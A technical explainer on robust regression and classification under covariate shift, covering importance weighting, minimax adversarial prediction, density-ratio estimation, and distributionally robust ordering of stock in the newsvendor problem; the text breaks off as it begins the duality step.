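# Robust covariate shift regression and robust optimisation under uncertain probabilities

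## Training on one distribution, predicting on another

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of a predictive model's inputs differs between training and use, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known outcomes in order to predict unknown ones, and its standard theory assumes that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Covariate shift violates this assumption, which often fails in practice. For example, a survey collects data only from people who choose to answer, and a clinic has results only for the patients it tested, but the model is then used to make predictions for everyone else.

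Two lines of work respond by preparing for a worst case. In machine learning, *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) presents a regression method whose predictions become less certain where training data are sparse. In operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2013) examines how to choose a decision that holds up when the probabilities behind it are only estimates.

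The *source distribution* is the distribution of the training data, and the *target distribution* is that of the data the model is used on. Brian Ziebart, a co-author of the 2016 regression paper, gives an example in an interview in *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has funded AI safety research. A self-driving car's image detector trained on clear daytime pictures might recognise 80 per cent of objects by day but 40 per cent on a rainy night (the figures are illustrative). Ziebart points out that the detector will also keep making strong predictions as if nothing had changed.

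Let x be the input, a picture, and y the outcome, whether the picture shows a pedestrian. Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between source and target, but p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the input, is the same in both. Dark, wet pictures are rare in the source and common in the target, but a given picture is equally likely to show a pedestrian in either collection. That p(y|x) stays the same is an assumption, which target data without outcomes cannot confirm.

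A loss function scores each prediction against what happened. Much of the work on covariate shift uses *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. With a large sample, a low average there is good evidence of a low average in use, but only if the source and target distributions are the same.

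### What a model should do after a shift

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, assumes plenty of labelled data from the source distribution and little or none from the target. The researchers want a model that often performs well on the target distribution and that "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. In their example, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, a problem some of the researchers had seen first-hand. A medical classifier with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for review.

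A method can easily meet one of the two requirements without the other. A detector that assigns a probability of 50% to every picture never overstates its confidence, but it is useless. One fitted by ERM may do well on most of the target and still give no sign of where it fails. Robust methods are prone to meeting one requirement by sacrificing the other.

### Reweighting the training data

The standard remedy for covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It keeps the training data and changes how much each example counts. Let s(x) and t(x) be the source and target densities, and let L(x) be the model's expected loss at input x. L(x) is the same in both worlds, because p(y|x) is. Then

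average target loss = ∫ t(x) L(x) dx = ∫ s(x) · [t(x)/s(x)] · L(x) dx,

and the right-hand side is an average over the *source*, with each example multiplied by the *importance weight* w(x) = t(x)/s(x). If rainy night pictures are five times as common in use as in training, each one counts five times. Minimising the weighted loss on an unlimited supply of source data therefore minimises the loss on the target, provided that the source gives some probability to every input that the target can produce.

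One common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then convert its probabilities into a density ratio using Bayes' rule. This requires no outcomes, but any error in the estimated weights affects the result. A more serious problem remains even when the weights are exactly right.

A few examples can end up with nearly all the weight. *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction* (Reddi, Póczos and Smola, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for how much data this leaves. The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one example far outweighs all the others combined.

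A one-dimensional case shows how fast the number falls. Let the source be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target the same distribution moved along by μ. Dividing one density by the other gives

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

Under the source the average weight is 1, as it always is. The squared weight is exp(2μx − μ²), and since the average of exp(2μx) under the source is exp(2μ²), the mean squared weight comes to exp(μ²). The effective sample size is then roughly n/exp(μ²). For 10,000 training points:

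| Shift μ, in standard deviations | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Training points expected beyond the target's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 | 228 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 | 13 |

At μ = 3, half of the target lies above x = 3, where the source has about 13 points in 10,000. A point at x = 3 has about 8,100 times the weight of a point at x = 0. The effective sample size also becomes an unreliable diagnostic at this distance. The mean squared weight of 8,103 comes almost wholly from points near x = 6, which a sample of this size almost never contains, so the effective sample size computed from the actual weights will usually be higher than the figure of 1.

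Small shifts add up across inputs. For independent inputs the mean squared weights multiply, so nine inputs that each shift by one standard deviation raise the mean squared weight as much as one input that shifts by three. If the target has the same mean as the source but at least twice the variance, the mean squared weight is infinite. More generally, Amodei and colleagues describe the variance of the estimate as "very large or even infinite" unless the two distributions are close. According to Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, the finite-sample guarantees for weighting require a finite mean squared weight, a condition that real data often violate.

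Reddi and colleagues report that, in practice, reweighting often does worse than ignoring the shift. They give the example of a true relation that is a straight line. A line fitted to the unweighted source data is then right everywhere, and weighting just reduces the effective sample size. Their method starts from the unweighted fit and uses the weights only to correct it. Li, Lam and Prusty (2020) note in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that replacing the weights with a very flexible regression brings high bias when training data are limited.

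Weighting does badly on the second part of the two-part demand because nothing in the procedure lowers the model's confidence when the effective sample size collapses. In an earlier paper on classifiers, *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart observe that fitting a model mainly to a few heavily weighted points often produces overconfident predictions on the target that change with each fresh sample.

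### A game between a predictor and an adversary

The alternative is to choose the prediction whose worst case is least bad. Mathematicians call this *minimax*, because it minimises a maximum, and usually describe it as a game. A predictor first chooses probabilities. An imaginary adversary then chooses the facts, within stated limits, to maximise the predictor's expected loss.

If the source never contains a certain kind of input, and the adversary can freely choose its yes-or-no outcome, the predictor minimises its maximum log loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69 whatever the adversary does. If the predictor instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the adversary makes the answer "no" and the loss is 4.6. The game therefore produces a cautious prediction without a separate rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

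The adversary has less freedom where training data exist. In Liu and Ziebart's 2014 classifier, the forerunner of the regression method, the adversary may pick any relation between input and outcome that reproduces certain averages measured on the source sample, such as the average brightness of the pictures that show a pedestrian. The predictions that solve this game become more certain as the source density rises relative to the target density, and they fall back to equal probabilities where the source has no data. Unlike weighting, the method therefore does not need the source to cover every input that the target can produce.

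Importance weighting is a special case of the adversarial approach. Liu and Ziebart prove that if the adversary has to match the *reweighted* averages on the target, the solution of the game is the model that weighting would have produced. The two methods therefore differ in how far they assume patterns in the source data carry over. Weighting assumes that they carry over to the whole target, while the 2014 classifier in its plain form holds the adversary to them only on the source.

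The plain form gives less informative predictions when there are many inputs. In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart sorted documents into six categories, training on the English and French versions of the texts and testing on the German and French versions. Ordinary logistic regression had a log loss of 11.04 and its weighted version 10.39, both far worse than random guessing. The robust classifier had a much lower loss of 2.44, but Liu and Ziebart concede that its predictions were close to uniform, so it avoided large losses mostly by not making confident predictions. Doing better required an extra assumption, and a variant that assumed that some of the features carry over reached 1.88.

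### Two things an adversary may control

Worst-case methods look alike mathematically but differ in what they let the adversary choose. In the regression of Chen and colleagues, as in the 2014 classifier, the analyst knows the distribution of the target inputs or estimates it from unlabelled data, and the adversary chooses the outcomes given those inputs. In the work of Ben-Tal and colleagues, the result of each decision in each scenario is known, and the adversary chooses the scenarios' probabilities from an *uncertainty set*, a collection of distributions around the estimated one. In machine learning, applying this second idea means training a model to minimise its worst-case loss over a set of distributions, which is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO).

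In the car example, the first kind of adversary keeps the share of rainy nights fixed and chooses what the unfamiliar pictures show. The second kind changes how often it rains at night but not the detector's error rates, which are 20 per cent by day and 60 per cent on rainy nights. The detector misses 24 per cent of objects overall if rainy nights make up a tenth of driving, and 32 per cent if the adversary raises that share to three tenths. Protection against one adversary does not protect against the other, so a detector that copes with any mix of familiar conditions may still be badly wrong about a condition it never saw.

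### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee in this field consists of a set of permitted target distributions and a bound on the expected loss that holds for all of them. For the second adversary above, the set contains the distributions in which rainy nights make up at most three tenths of driving, and the bound is 32 per cent. If the true share is one half, the error is 40 per cent, but this does not violate the guarantee because that distribution is outside the set. Allowing every share from none to all would include it, but would raise the bound to 60 per cent, which tells the buyer of the car very little. Much of the skill lies in choosing a set wide enough to contain the real target distribution but narrow enough to give a useful bound.

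For the robust classifiers, the expected log loss on the target is at most the *entropy* of the model's predictions there, which is the average log loss one would expect if the model's own probabilities were correct. This bound holds as long as the true relation between input and outcome is among those the adversary could have chosen. On average, then, the model cannot be more wrong than its stated uncertainty implies, which bears directly on the demand that a model should register its own failures. The bound applies only to the average over the target distribution, not to any single picture.

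Liu and Ziebart prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss of the model learned from m examples exceeds the best attainable worst-case loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The theorem assumes the source and target densities are known accurately. In their experiments they had to estimate the density ratio with logistic regression, so the theorem does not strictly cover the method as they ran it.

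### Contact with AI safety

Neither founding paper is framed as safety research, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites neither of them. It does cite Shimodaira's paper and several on robust control under uncertain transition probabilities, a related branch of worst-case planning. The link to safety research came partly through funding. The interview with Ziebart belongs to a series on the Future of Life Institute's safety grants, though the experiments it describes concern ambiguous object outlines in images, not covariate shift as such. Another grant went to Percy Liang at Stanford for work on the other kind of adversary. The institute's project summary, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, proposes minimax training for any target distribution within a "safe" family, and run-time tests to detect when the assumptions fail.

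In 2017 Anqi Liu, another co-author of the regression paper, gave a contributed talk, *Robust Covariate Shift with Exact Loss Functions*, at the NeurIPS workshop on Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Her paper with Ziebart on the same subject, from the same year, solves the game directly for the share of wrong answers, which many users care about, instead of the more convenient log loss. On four small public datasets with an artificial shift and 100 training examples each, its classifier was the most accurate of four methods. It beat the next best by one to three percentage points, though on one dataset the lead was within statistical noise.

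*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tries to match each cause of distribution shift with a safety problem. It pairs covariate shift, which it calls "individual selection bias", with the pruning of large training sets so that researchers with little computing power can study advanced models. This is surprisingly far from the example of the overconfident speech recogniser, and the case for worst-case methods still rests on the danger Amodei and colleagues described, errors that nobody notices.

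## Regression that returns to a base guess where data are thin: Chen and colleagues, 2016

When the outcome is yes or no, a model without relevant data can default to a probability of 0.5. Regression predicts a number, such as a price or a force, and has no equivalent default because no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. The method in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* therefore needs a *base distribution*, f₀(y|x), which the analyst chooses in advance as the default prediction. The model follows the training data where they are plentiful and returns to f₀ where they are thin.

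The *inverse weight* r(x) = s(x)/t(x) controls how far the prediction returns to the base guess. It is the reciprocal of the importance weight w(x), so an input that is five times as common in use as in training has r = 0.2.

### The game and its solution

The predictor chooses a distribution f(y|x) for each input, and the adversary chooses the supposedly true one, g(y|x). The score is the expected log loss on the target, measured relative to the base distribution:

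score = ∫ t(x) ∫ g(y|x) · [log f₀(y|x) − log f(y|x)] dy dx.

The predictor minimises the score and the adversary maximises it. A predictor that copies f₀ scores zero, so a negative score is an improvement on f₀.

To limit the adversary, the analyst picks some functions of input and outcome, such as y² and xy, called features and written Φ(x,y). Their averages over the training sample form a list of numbers, c. The adversary may choose any g whose feature averages match c to within a tolerance η when the inputs come from the source. The tolerance allows for sampling error in c. In *Distributionally Robust Learning under Covariate Shift*, a summary of her own work, Anqi Liu distinguishes this adversary, which controls the outcomes, from the more familiar one that tampers with the inputs.

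The score is an average over the target distribution, but the constraint applies to the source distribution. An adversary can therefore satisfy the constraint mostly through inputs that are common in the source and rare in the target, and worsen the score on other inputs.

The score is convex in f and linear in g, so the outcome of the game is the same whichever player moves first. Suppose the adversary does. The predictor's best reply to a known g is g itself, since no other probabilities give a lower expected log loss. The score then becomes

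−∫ t(x) ∫ g(y|x) log[g(y|x)/f₀(y|x)] dy dx.

The inner integral is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of g from the base distribution f₀, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The adversary maximises the negative of its average, so it picks the g that stays closest to f₀ on the target while reproducing the source averages. The predictor uses that g as the model.

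A Lagrange multiplier attaches a price to each constraint. Let θ be the list of prices, ignore the tolerance for the moment, and let λ(x) be the multiplier that keeps the probabilities at each x adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y|x) to zero gives

t(x) · [log(f(y|x)/f₀(y|x)) + 1] + s(x) · θ·Φ(x,y) + λ(x) = 0.

Dividing by t(x) and solving for f gives

f(y|x) = f₀(y|x) · exp(−r(x) θ·Φ(x,y)) / Z(x),

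where Z(x) makes the probabilities at x add up to one. The inverse weight appears because the target density multiplies the cost of leaving f₀, while the source density multiplies the constraint. As r(x) goes to zero the exponential goes to one, and only f₀ remains.

### Fitting θ without outcomes from the target

The best θ is the one that maximises the expected log-likelihood on the target. This looks impossible to compute, because the outcomes there are unknown. Its derivative, however, is

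(average of Φ over source inputs, with outcomes drawn from f) − c.

The target density drops out because t(x) · r(x) = s(x). Both terms need only source data, so a computer can start from any θ and repeatedly step along this derivative. Any local optimum is also the global optimum, so the steps lead to it. A tolerance of η on each feature adds a penalty of η times the sum of the absolute values of θ's entries, a common way to limit overfitting when data are scarce.

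Importance weighting estimates the target loss from a weighted sample, so its estimate is subject to the variance of the weights. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the derivative contains unweighted averages over the source. In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart call this the main difference between the two approaches, and their theorem on sample size, which gives an error proportional to 1/m, depends on it.

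### The Gaussian case

The formula becomes simple when the base distribution is normal, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the features are all the products of pairs from x and y. Call the multiplier on y² M_yy and the one on the product of x and y M_yx. With a single input,

θ·Φ(x,y) = M_yy y² + 2M_yx xy + (a term without y).

The term without y cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities. Adding r(x) times the rest to the exponent of the normal base leaves a quadratic in y, so the prediction is normal too. Collecting the y² terms gives the *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, and collecting the y terms gives the mean:

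precision = 2r(x)M_yy + 1/σ₀²

mean = variance × (−2r(x)M_yx x + μ₀/σ₀²).

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeat the derivation in an appendix to *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* and credit it to Chen and colleagues. They study systems that pick an action and receive only that action's reward. If y is the reward and x is the situation and action together, their formulas for the mean and variance match the two lines above.

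The mean is an average, weighted by precision, of the line that the data support, y = −(M_yx/M_yy)x, and the base mean, μ₀. The line has precision 2r(x)M_yy and the base mean has precision 1/σ₀². For example, suppose 2M_yy = 4, −2M_yx = 8 and μ₀ = 0, so that the line is y = 2x. The table shows the predictions at x = 1, where the line gives y = 2, for a narrow and a wide base distribution.

| r(x) | Mean, σ₀² = 1 | Variance, σ₀² = 1 | Mean, σ₀² = 100 | Variance, σ₀² = 100 |
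|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 20.0 |

With the narrow base, the prediction has almost reached N(0, 1) by r = 0.01. With the wide base, the mean stays close to the line while the variance grows eightyfold. Actually fitting the model would give a different θ for each base distribution and each target, but the pattern would be the same. The value of σ₀² determines whether predictions depart from the trend in the data or extend it with growing error bars, and the analyst has to choose that value because the derivation does not fix it.

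The choice of base can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a normal source and a target shifted by three standard deviations, r(x) is 0.011 at the centre of the target, x = 3, where the line gives 6. With the θ above, the narrow base leads to a prediction of 0.26 with a standard deviation of about 1. If the line is right, this is the kind of confident error the method is meant to prevent. The wide base leads to a prediction of 4.9 with a standard deviation of 4.3, which puts 6 well within one standard deviation.

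Setting r(x) = 1 everywhere removes the shift from the formula. The variance is then the same at every input, and the method reduces to ordinary regression pulled towards the base distribution. Guo and colleagues use this version as a baseline to separate the effect of the density ratio from that of the pull.

### The regression's record

Chen and colleagues object that reweighting introduces "strong inductive biases that are highly extrapolative", meaning that a weighted model still extends its assumed shape into regions where no data support it. They report benefits from their own method on several regression tasks.

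The normal form is itself an assumption about the distribution's shape. Guo and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic data in which the log-probability of the outcome was a cubic function of input and outcome. They drew 500 training inputs from N(0, 1) and 500 test inputs from N(1, 2), and restricted the outcome to 0 or 1 to keep the computation manageable. Over ten runs, the mean squared error was 0.49 for linear regression, 0.42 for robust regression with quadratic features, and 0.31 for robust regression with cubic features. The cubic version has no closed form, so predictions required sampling. They still recommend the normal form when the analyst knows little about how the data arose.

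### What the guarantee covers

The general solution has a neat property. At any input and outcome, the loss of f minus the loss of f₀ is log Z(x) + r(x) θ·Φ(x,y). Averaged over the target, the second term is an average of θ·Φ over the *source*, and the constraints fix that average. With zero tolerance, every relation between input and outcome that the constraints permit therefore gives exactly the same relative loss. With some tolerance the equality becomes a bound:

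expected target log loss of f ≤ expected target log loss of f₀ − average over the target of KL(f‖f₀).

On the target, the model does at least as well as the base distribution, and beats it by at least the model's average distance from the base. This holds if r(x) is correct and the true p(y|x), which is the same in source and target, reproduces the feature averages to within the tolerance.

If a classifier's base distribution gives every class the same probability, the loss of f₀ is a known constant, which is the entropy bound on the robust classifiers' loss. Liu and Ziebart credit that version of the bound to *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015). Regression has no such constant. A base distribution of N(0, 1) has a log loss of 18.9 when the outcome is 6, so a model can do slightly better and still predict badly. A useful absolute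 bound therefore needs a separate reason to think that the base distribution is tolerable on the target.

Like the entropy bound, this bound holds only on average over the target distribution, and it concerns log loss. Bounding squared error or a classifier's accuracy requires another theorem.

Guo and colleagues supply one for squared error. They assume that the base mean has an expected squared error of at most H on the target, and that no importance weight exceeds a constant C. Let m be the share of the target in which r(x) is not zero. Then, with high probability,

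expected squared error on the target ≤ m·C·(average predicted variance on the training data + error terms) + (1 − m)·H.

The error terms cover imperfect optimisation and the limited sample, and part of them shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the source misses the target entirely, m is zero and the bound is H, whereas ERM has no bound. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method stays robust under large shifts. The bound is much weaker for inputs that the source covers thinly. An input with r(x) = 0.0001 counts towards m and requires C to be at least 10,000. For a normal source with a shifted normal target, no finite C exists. The theorem is therefore informative when the source covers the target well or leaves parts of it out altogether, but it is of little use in between, where most practical shifts lie.

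### The classifier that came first

The regression grew out of the classifier that Liu and Ziebart published in 2014. Its formula is the same, with a uniform base distribution and the opposite sign convention for θ:

f(y|x) = exp(r(x) θ·Φ(x,y)) / Z(x).

When r(x) = 1, this is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a class. The inverse weight flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Predictions become extremely certain at inputs where the target density is close to zero, as Liu and Ziebart note, but such inputs hardly ever occur in use.

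The robust classifier and importance-weighted logistic regression are both special cases of a method whose constraints use a third density, q(x), over which the patterns in the source data are assumed to hold. The adversary must match the feature averages under q, which the analyst estimates by giving each training example a weight of q(x)/s(x). By the same derivation as before, q(x)/t(x) replaces r(x) in the exponent. Setting q to the source density gives the robust classifier, while setting it to the target density makes the ratio in the exponent one and the weights t(x)/s(x), which gives logistic regression on reweighted data.

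Liu and Ziebart tested the robust classifier on four public datasets, including one of 8,124 mushrooms to be classified as edible or poisonous. They drew a source sample with a random bias towards some inputs and an unbiased target sample, and repeated this 50 times for each dataset. They measured log loss with base-2 logarithms, so giving both classes a probability of 0.5 scores exactly 1. The robust classifier did better than this on all four datasets. Logistic regression and its weighted version did significantly worse than this on three, even though Liu and Ziebart had restrained both methods heavily to avoid extreme predictions.

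On the fourth dataset, Nursery, which ranks applications for nursery school places, the two ordinary methods instead predicted better than the robust classifier. They relied on patterns in the biased sample, and those patterns carried over to the target. Liu and Ziebart write that their approach is "not a panacea". Even on the Car dataset, where the robust classifier predicted better on average, weighting did better in some of the 50 samples. The results also depend on a cap that Liu and Ziebart placed on the density ratios to limit the damage from poor estimates.

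### Too much caution

An adversary with few constraints can satisfy them and still leave predictions on the target population almost as uncertain as an even guess. Suppose nine-tenths of a clinic's records come from adults and one-tenth from children, and the model will serve a population with the shares reversed. In the records, 80 per cent of patients recover. If matching that percentage is the only constraint, r is 9 for adults and 1/9 for children, and the solution gives adults an 83 per cent chance of recovery and children 50.5 per cent. These figures average 80 per cent over the records, so the constraint holds, but the prediction is close to an even guess for children, who make up most of the target population. In natural logarithms, the expected log loss on the target is 0.67, against 0.69 for an even guess.

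Liu and Ziebart recognised this in 2014 and concluded that features in these models stop the adversary from moving all the certainty away from the target, whereas in logistic regression they determine how the model extends a pattern. In the clinic example, adding the recovery rate of children as a second feature is enough to prevent this. If that rate is also 80 per cent, the model predicts 80 per cent recovery for both groups and the loss falls to 0.50.

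Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, extend this remedy with kernels, functions that measure how alike two examples are and so let a model use a vast number of features without computing each one. They prove that if the kernel is sufficiently rich and r(x) is accurate, the classifier's target loss converges to the best attainable as the sample grows. With enough features and data, the adversary has no freedom left, and the classifier's predictions are no longer cautious wherever the source has data.

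Their experiments used samples of 200 for the first four datasets below and 2,000 for the last two, which consist of handwritten digits with noise added to the target images. The second column gives the loss of a guess that gives every class equal probability, calculated from the number of classes. The columns after it give the average log loss on the target data, in base 2.

| Dataset (classes) | Even guess | Robust | Kernel robust | Weighting | Kernel weighting |
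|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (4) | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 4.94 | 87.69 |
| Segment (7) | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 4.01 | 83.75 |
| Sat (7) | 2.81 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 8.95 | 111.57 |
| Abalone (3) | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 6.91 |
| Digits 3 and 8 (2) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Digits 7 and 9 (2) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Kernels made the weighted classifier far worse on the small samples but never hurt the robust one, so an analyst can add features to the robust classifier without much fear. But kernels did little to reduce its caution where that caution was greatest. On the first four datasets the robust classifiers stayed close to an even guess, and on Abalone they were no better than one. The clear gains came on the digits, where the samples were ten times as large and weighting also worked reasonably well.

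On the Vehicle dataset, the kernel robust classifier picked the right class 38 per cent of the time and ordinary kernel logistic regression 37 per cent, yet logistic regression had a log loss of 16.41. The two methods were about equally inaccurate, but only the robust classifier gave probabilities that reflected this. That difference is most of what matters for a system that hands doubtful cases to a person, but it hardly matters for one that has to act on its best guess.

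Liu and Ziebart tried a different remedy in their other 2017 paper, choosing a density q between source and target. On a synthetic problem with 100 points, they widened q in steps. The target loss fell at first, then rose when q reached the target, because the model had begun to extend the noise in the training labels along with the pattern.

Choosing q for many inputs is hard, so Chen and colleagues let each group of inputs, or *view*, have its own q. If an analyst believes that the relationship between an input and the outcome also holds in the target, the exponent for that input contains only its own density ratio, not the joint ratio for all inputs. If nine independent inputs each shift by one standard deviation, for example, the ratio for a single input at the centre of the target is 0.61, but the joint ratio is 0.011, which returns the prediction almost to the base distribution.

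The drawback is that the analyst must measure the features of that view on a reweighted sample, with weights that correct for all the other inputs. With eight others, the mean squared weight is about 3,000, so the constraints have the same problem as importance weighting. Views help when the shift is concentrated in a few inputs and the trusted ones barely shift. On a dataset of spam and ordinary email, the version with views had a log loss of 0.853, against 0.969 for importance weighting and 1.804 for the plain robust classifier.

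By that last figure, the plain robust classifier did worse than the guess it is supposed to fall back on, an even guess between two classes, which scores 1 in base-2 logarithms and 0.69 in natural ones. The theory rules this out when its conditions hold, so at least one of them must have failed here, with 100 training examples and an estimated density ratio.

Using the share of wrong answers instead of log loss, as in the same 2017 paper, turns the game at each input into a small linear programme, a standard problem that a computer solves exactly. The resulting predictions are more confident where source and target overlap, whereas under log loss confidence fades gradually from the best-covered inputs outwards.

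### Estimating the density ratio

All these methods treat r(x) as known, and in practice someone has to estimate it. Li and colleagues' 2020 paper on weighting describes a popular technique called kernel mean matching, which looks for weights under which the source and target samples agree on the averages of a large set of features. The papers on robust classifiers after 2014, and Guo and colleagues, instead use a source-versus-target classifier, in their case logistic regression, and compute

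r(x) = [P(source|x) / P(target|x)] × [number of target inputs / number of source inputs].

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that logistic regression has the right form for the ratio if both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions, and the features suit that family. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the logarithm of r(x) is a straight line in x, so x is the only feature needed. If the variances differ, the logarithm also contains x², and a classifier that uses only x will get the tails wrong. Liu and Ziebart used only first-order features and judged them sufficient in most cases. The 2025 paper also proves that any classifier trained with log loss yields a ratio with guarantees, so long as the user cuts off the ratio's extreme values before using it for importance weights.

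If the estimated ratio r(x) is wrong, the robust methods compute the exact solution for a target whose density is proportional to the source density divided by the estimate, and their guarantee covers that target instead of the true one. If the estimate is too high by the same factor everywhere, the two targets are the same and the fit shrinks θ to compensate, although a penalty on θ can upset this slightly. Errors therefore harm the predictions only when they vary from input to input. For example, if the estimate is 0.1 at an input where the true ratio is 0.01, the narrow-base prediction in the earlier table has a variance of 0.71 instead of 0.96, and its mean moves seven times as far from the base as it would with the true ratio.

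Where source data are very thin, errors in the estimated r(x) have little effect on the robust prediction. Mistaking an r(x) of 0.001 for 0.0001 raises an importance weight from 1,000 to 10,000, but the robust prediction returns to f₀ at either value. The greater danger is a classifier that separates the two samples too easily. With many inputs, it can usually find some combination that distinguishes source from target, so the estimated r(x) is close to zero across the target and every prediction falls back to f₀. Liu and Ziebart give this explanation for the near-uniform predictions on their translated documents. Stronger regularisation of the classifier pulls r(x) towards one and so indirectly makes the final model less cautious.

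The analyst also uses the ratio to tune the method. Because no outcomes are available from the target, Liu and colleagues chose the penalty on θ by cross-validation, testing the model on held-out parts of the training data and weighting those tests by w(x). They acknowledge that this procedure could have high variance, and they left the analysis of inaccurate ratios to future work.

Guo and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when the ratio has to be estimated. They compared families of estimators across 1,260 combinations of dataset, decision rule and shift. The family that used the full ratio was the most accurate in 607 combinations when they supplied the true ratio, but in only 161 when they had to estimate it, which was hard to do. Another family used a simpler ratio that deliberately ignored part of the shift, namely the change in the situations the system faces. It was the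 most accurate in 372 combinations with the true ratio and 690 with an estimated one.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) studies ratios that have no upper limit, as with the shifted normal distributions, and finds that the behaviour of the ratio's tails determines how well anyone can control the error on the target. In its simulations, a model fitted to the source data with no correction could outperform the corrected models, even when the corrections used the true density ratio.

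## Stocking a shop when demand probabilities are uncertain: Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2013

A shopkeeper who orders stock before knowing the demand can usually work out what each level of demand would bring in, but can only estimate how likely each level is. The second kind of adversary, which changes the probabilities of known scenarios, fits this problem. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys the day's papers in the morning and risks either running out and losing sales or having papers left over that sell for little.

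*Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* uses this problem as its numerical test. Let Q be the order and d the demand. The shop pays c per unit and sells at v. It recovers a salvage value s on each unsold unit and loses l, perhaps in goodwill, on each unit of demand it cannot meet. Then

profit = v·min(d, Q) + s·max(Q − d, 0) − l·max(d − Q, 0) − c·Q.

The 2011 discussion-paper version lists twelve items. The first costs 4, sells at 6, and has a salvage value of 2 and a shortage cost of 4. Its demand is 4, 8 or 10, with estimated probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

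| Order | Profit if demand is 4 | If 8 | If 10 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −8 | −16 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | −4 | 12 | 20 | 8 |

Every order from 8 to 10 has the same expected profit, so a shopkeeper who trusts the estimated probabilities has no reason to prefer one to another. But the profits from an order of 10 vary more with demand than those from an order of 8, so its expected profit is more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

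### Which probabilities the order must withstand

Let q be the list of estimated probabilities and p a list that the adversary might choose instead. A *φ-divergence* measures how far p lies from q:

I(p, q) = Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is the factor by which the adversary inflates or shrinks the probability of scenario i, and φ sets the charge for doing so. Taking φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the modified chi-squared distance, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ. Taking φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the previous section. The uncertainty set contains every list of probabilities with I(p, q) ≤ ρ.

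Statistical theory supplies a value for the radius ρ. Suppose q consists of the frequencies of m scenarios in N independent observations, and p is the distribution that produced them. If φ is smooth near 1, then for large N the quantity 2N·I(p, q)/φ''(1) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Setting

ρ = φ''(1)/(2N) × (the 95% quantile of that distribution)

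therefore gives a set that contains the true probabilities in about 95 of every 100 samples. For the shop's first item, with three scenarios, the quantile is 5.99. With N = 50 and the modified chi-squared distance, whose φ''(1) is 2, ρ is 0.12.

The radius grows as the shop divides demand into more levels. With 101 levels instead of three, the quantile is 124 and ρ at N = 50 is 2.5. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that a statistical model with fewer parameters than scenarios gives a smaller set at the same confidence level, if the model is right. They also describe a correction for small samples, where the chi-squared approximation is poor.

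### From infinitely many constraints to one

Robust optimisation requires a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value that the uncertain numbers can take within a given set. Duchi (2020), in *Robustness and Optimization*, shows the benefit with a production plan for two drugs. If two figures for the composition of the raw materials vary by 0.5% and 2%, the ordinary plan often loses 15% to 20% of its profit, while a robust plan provably loses no more than 6%.

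The shop's order must earn at least some amount z under every p in the set. This gives infinitely many constraints, one for each p, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Duality reduces them to a single constraint.

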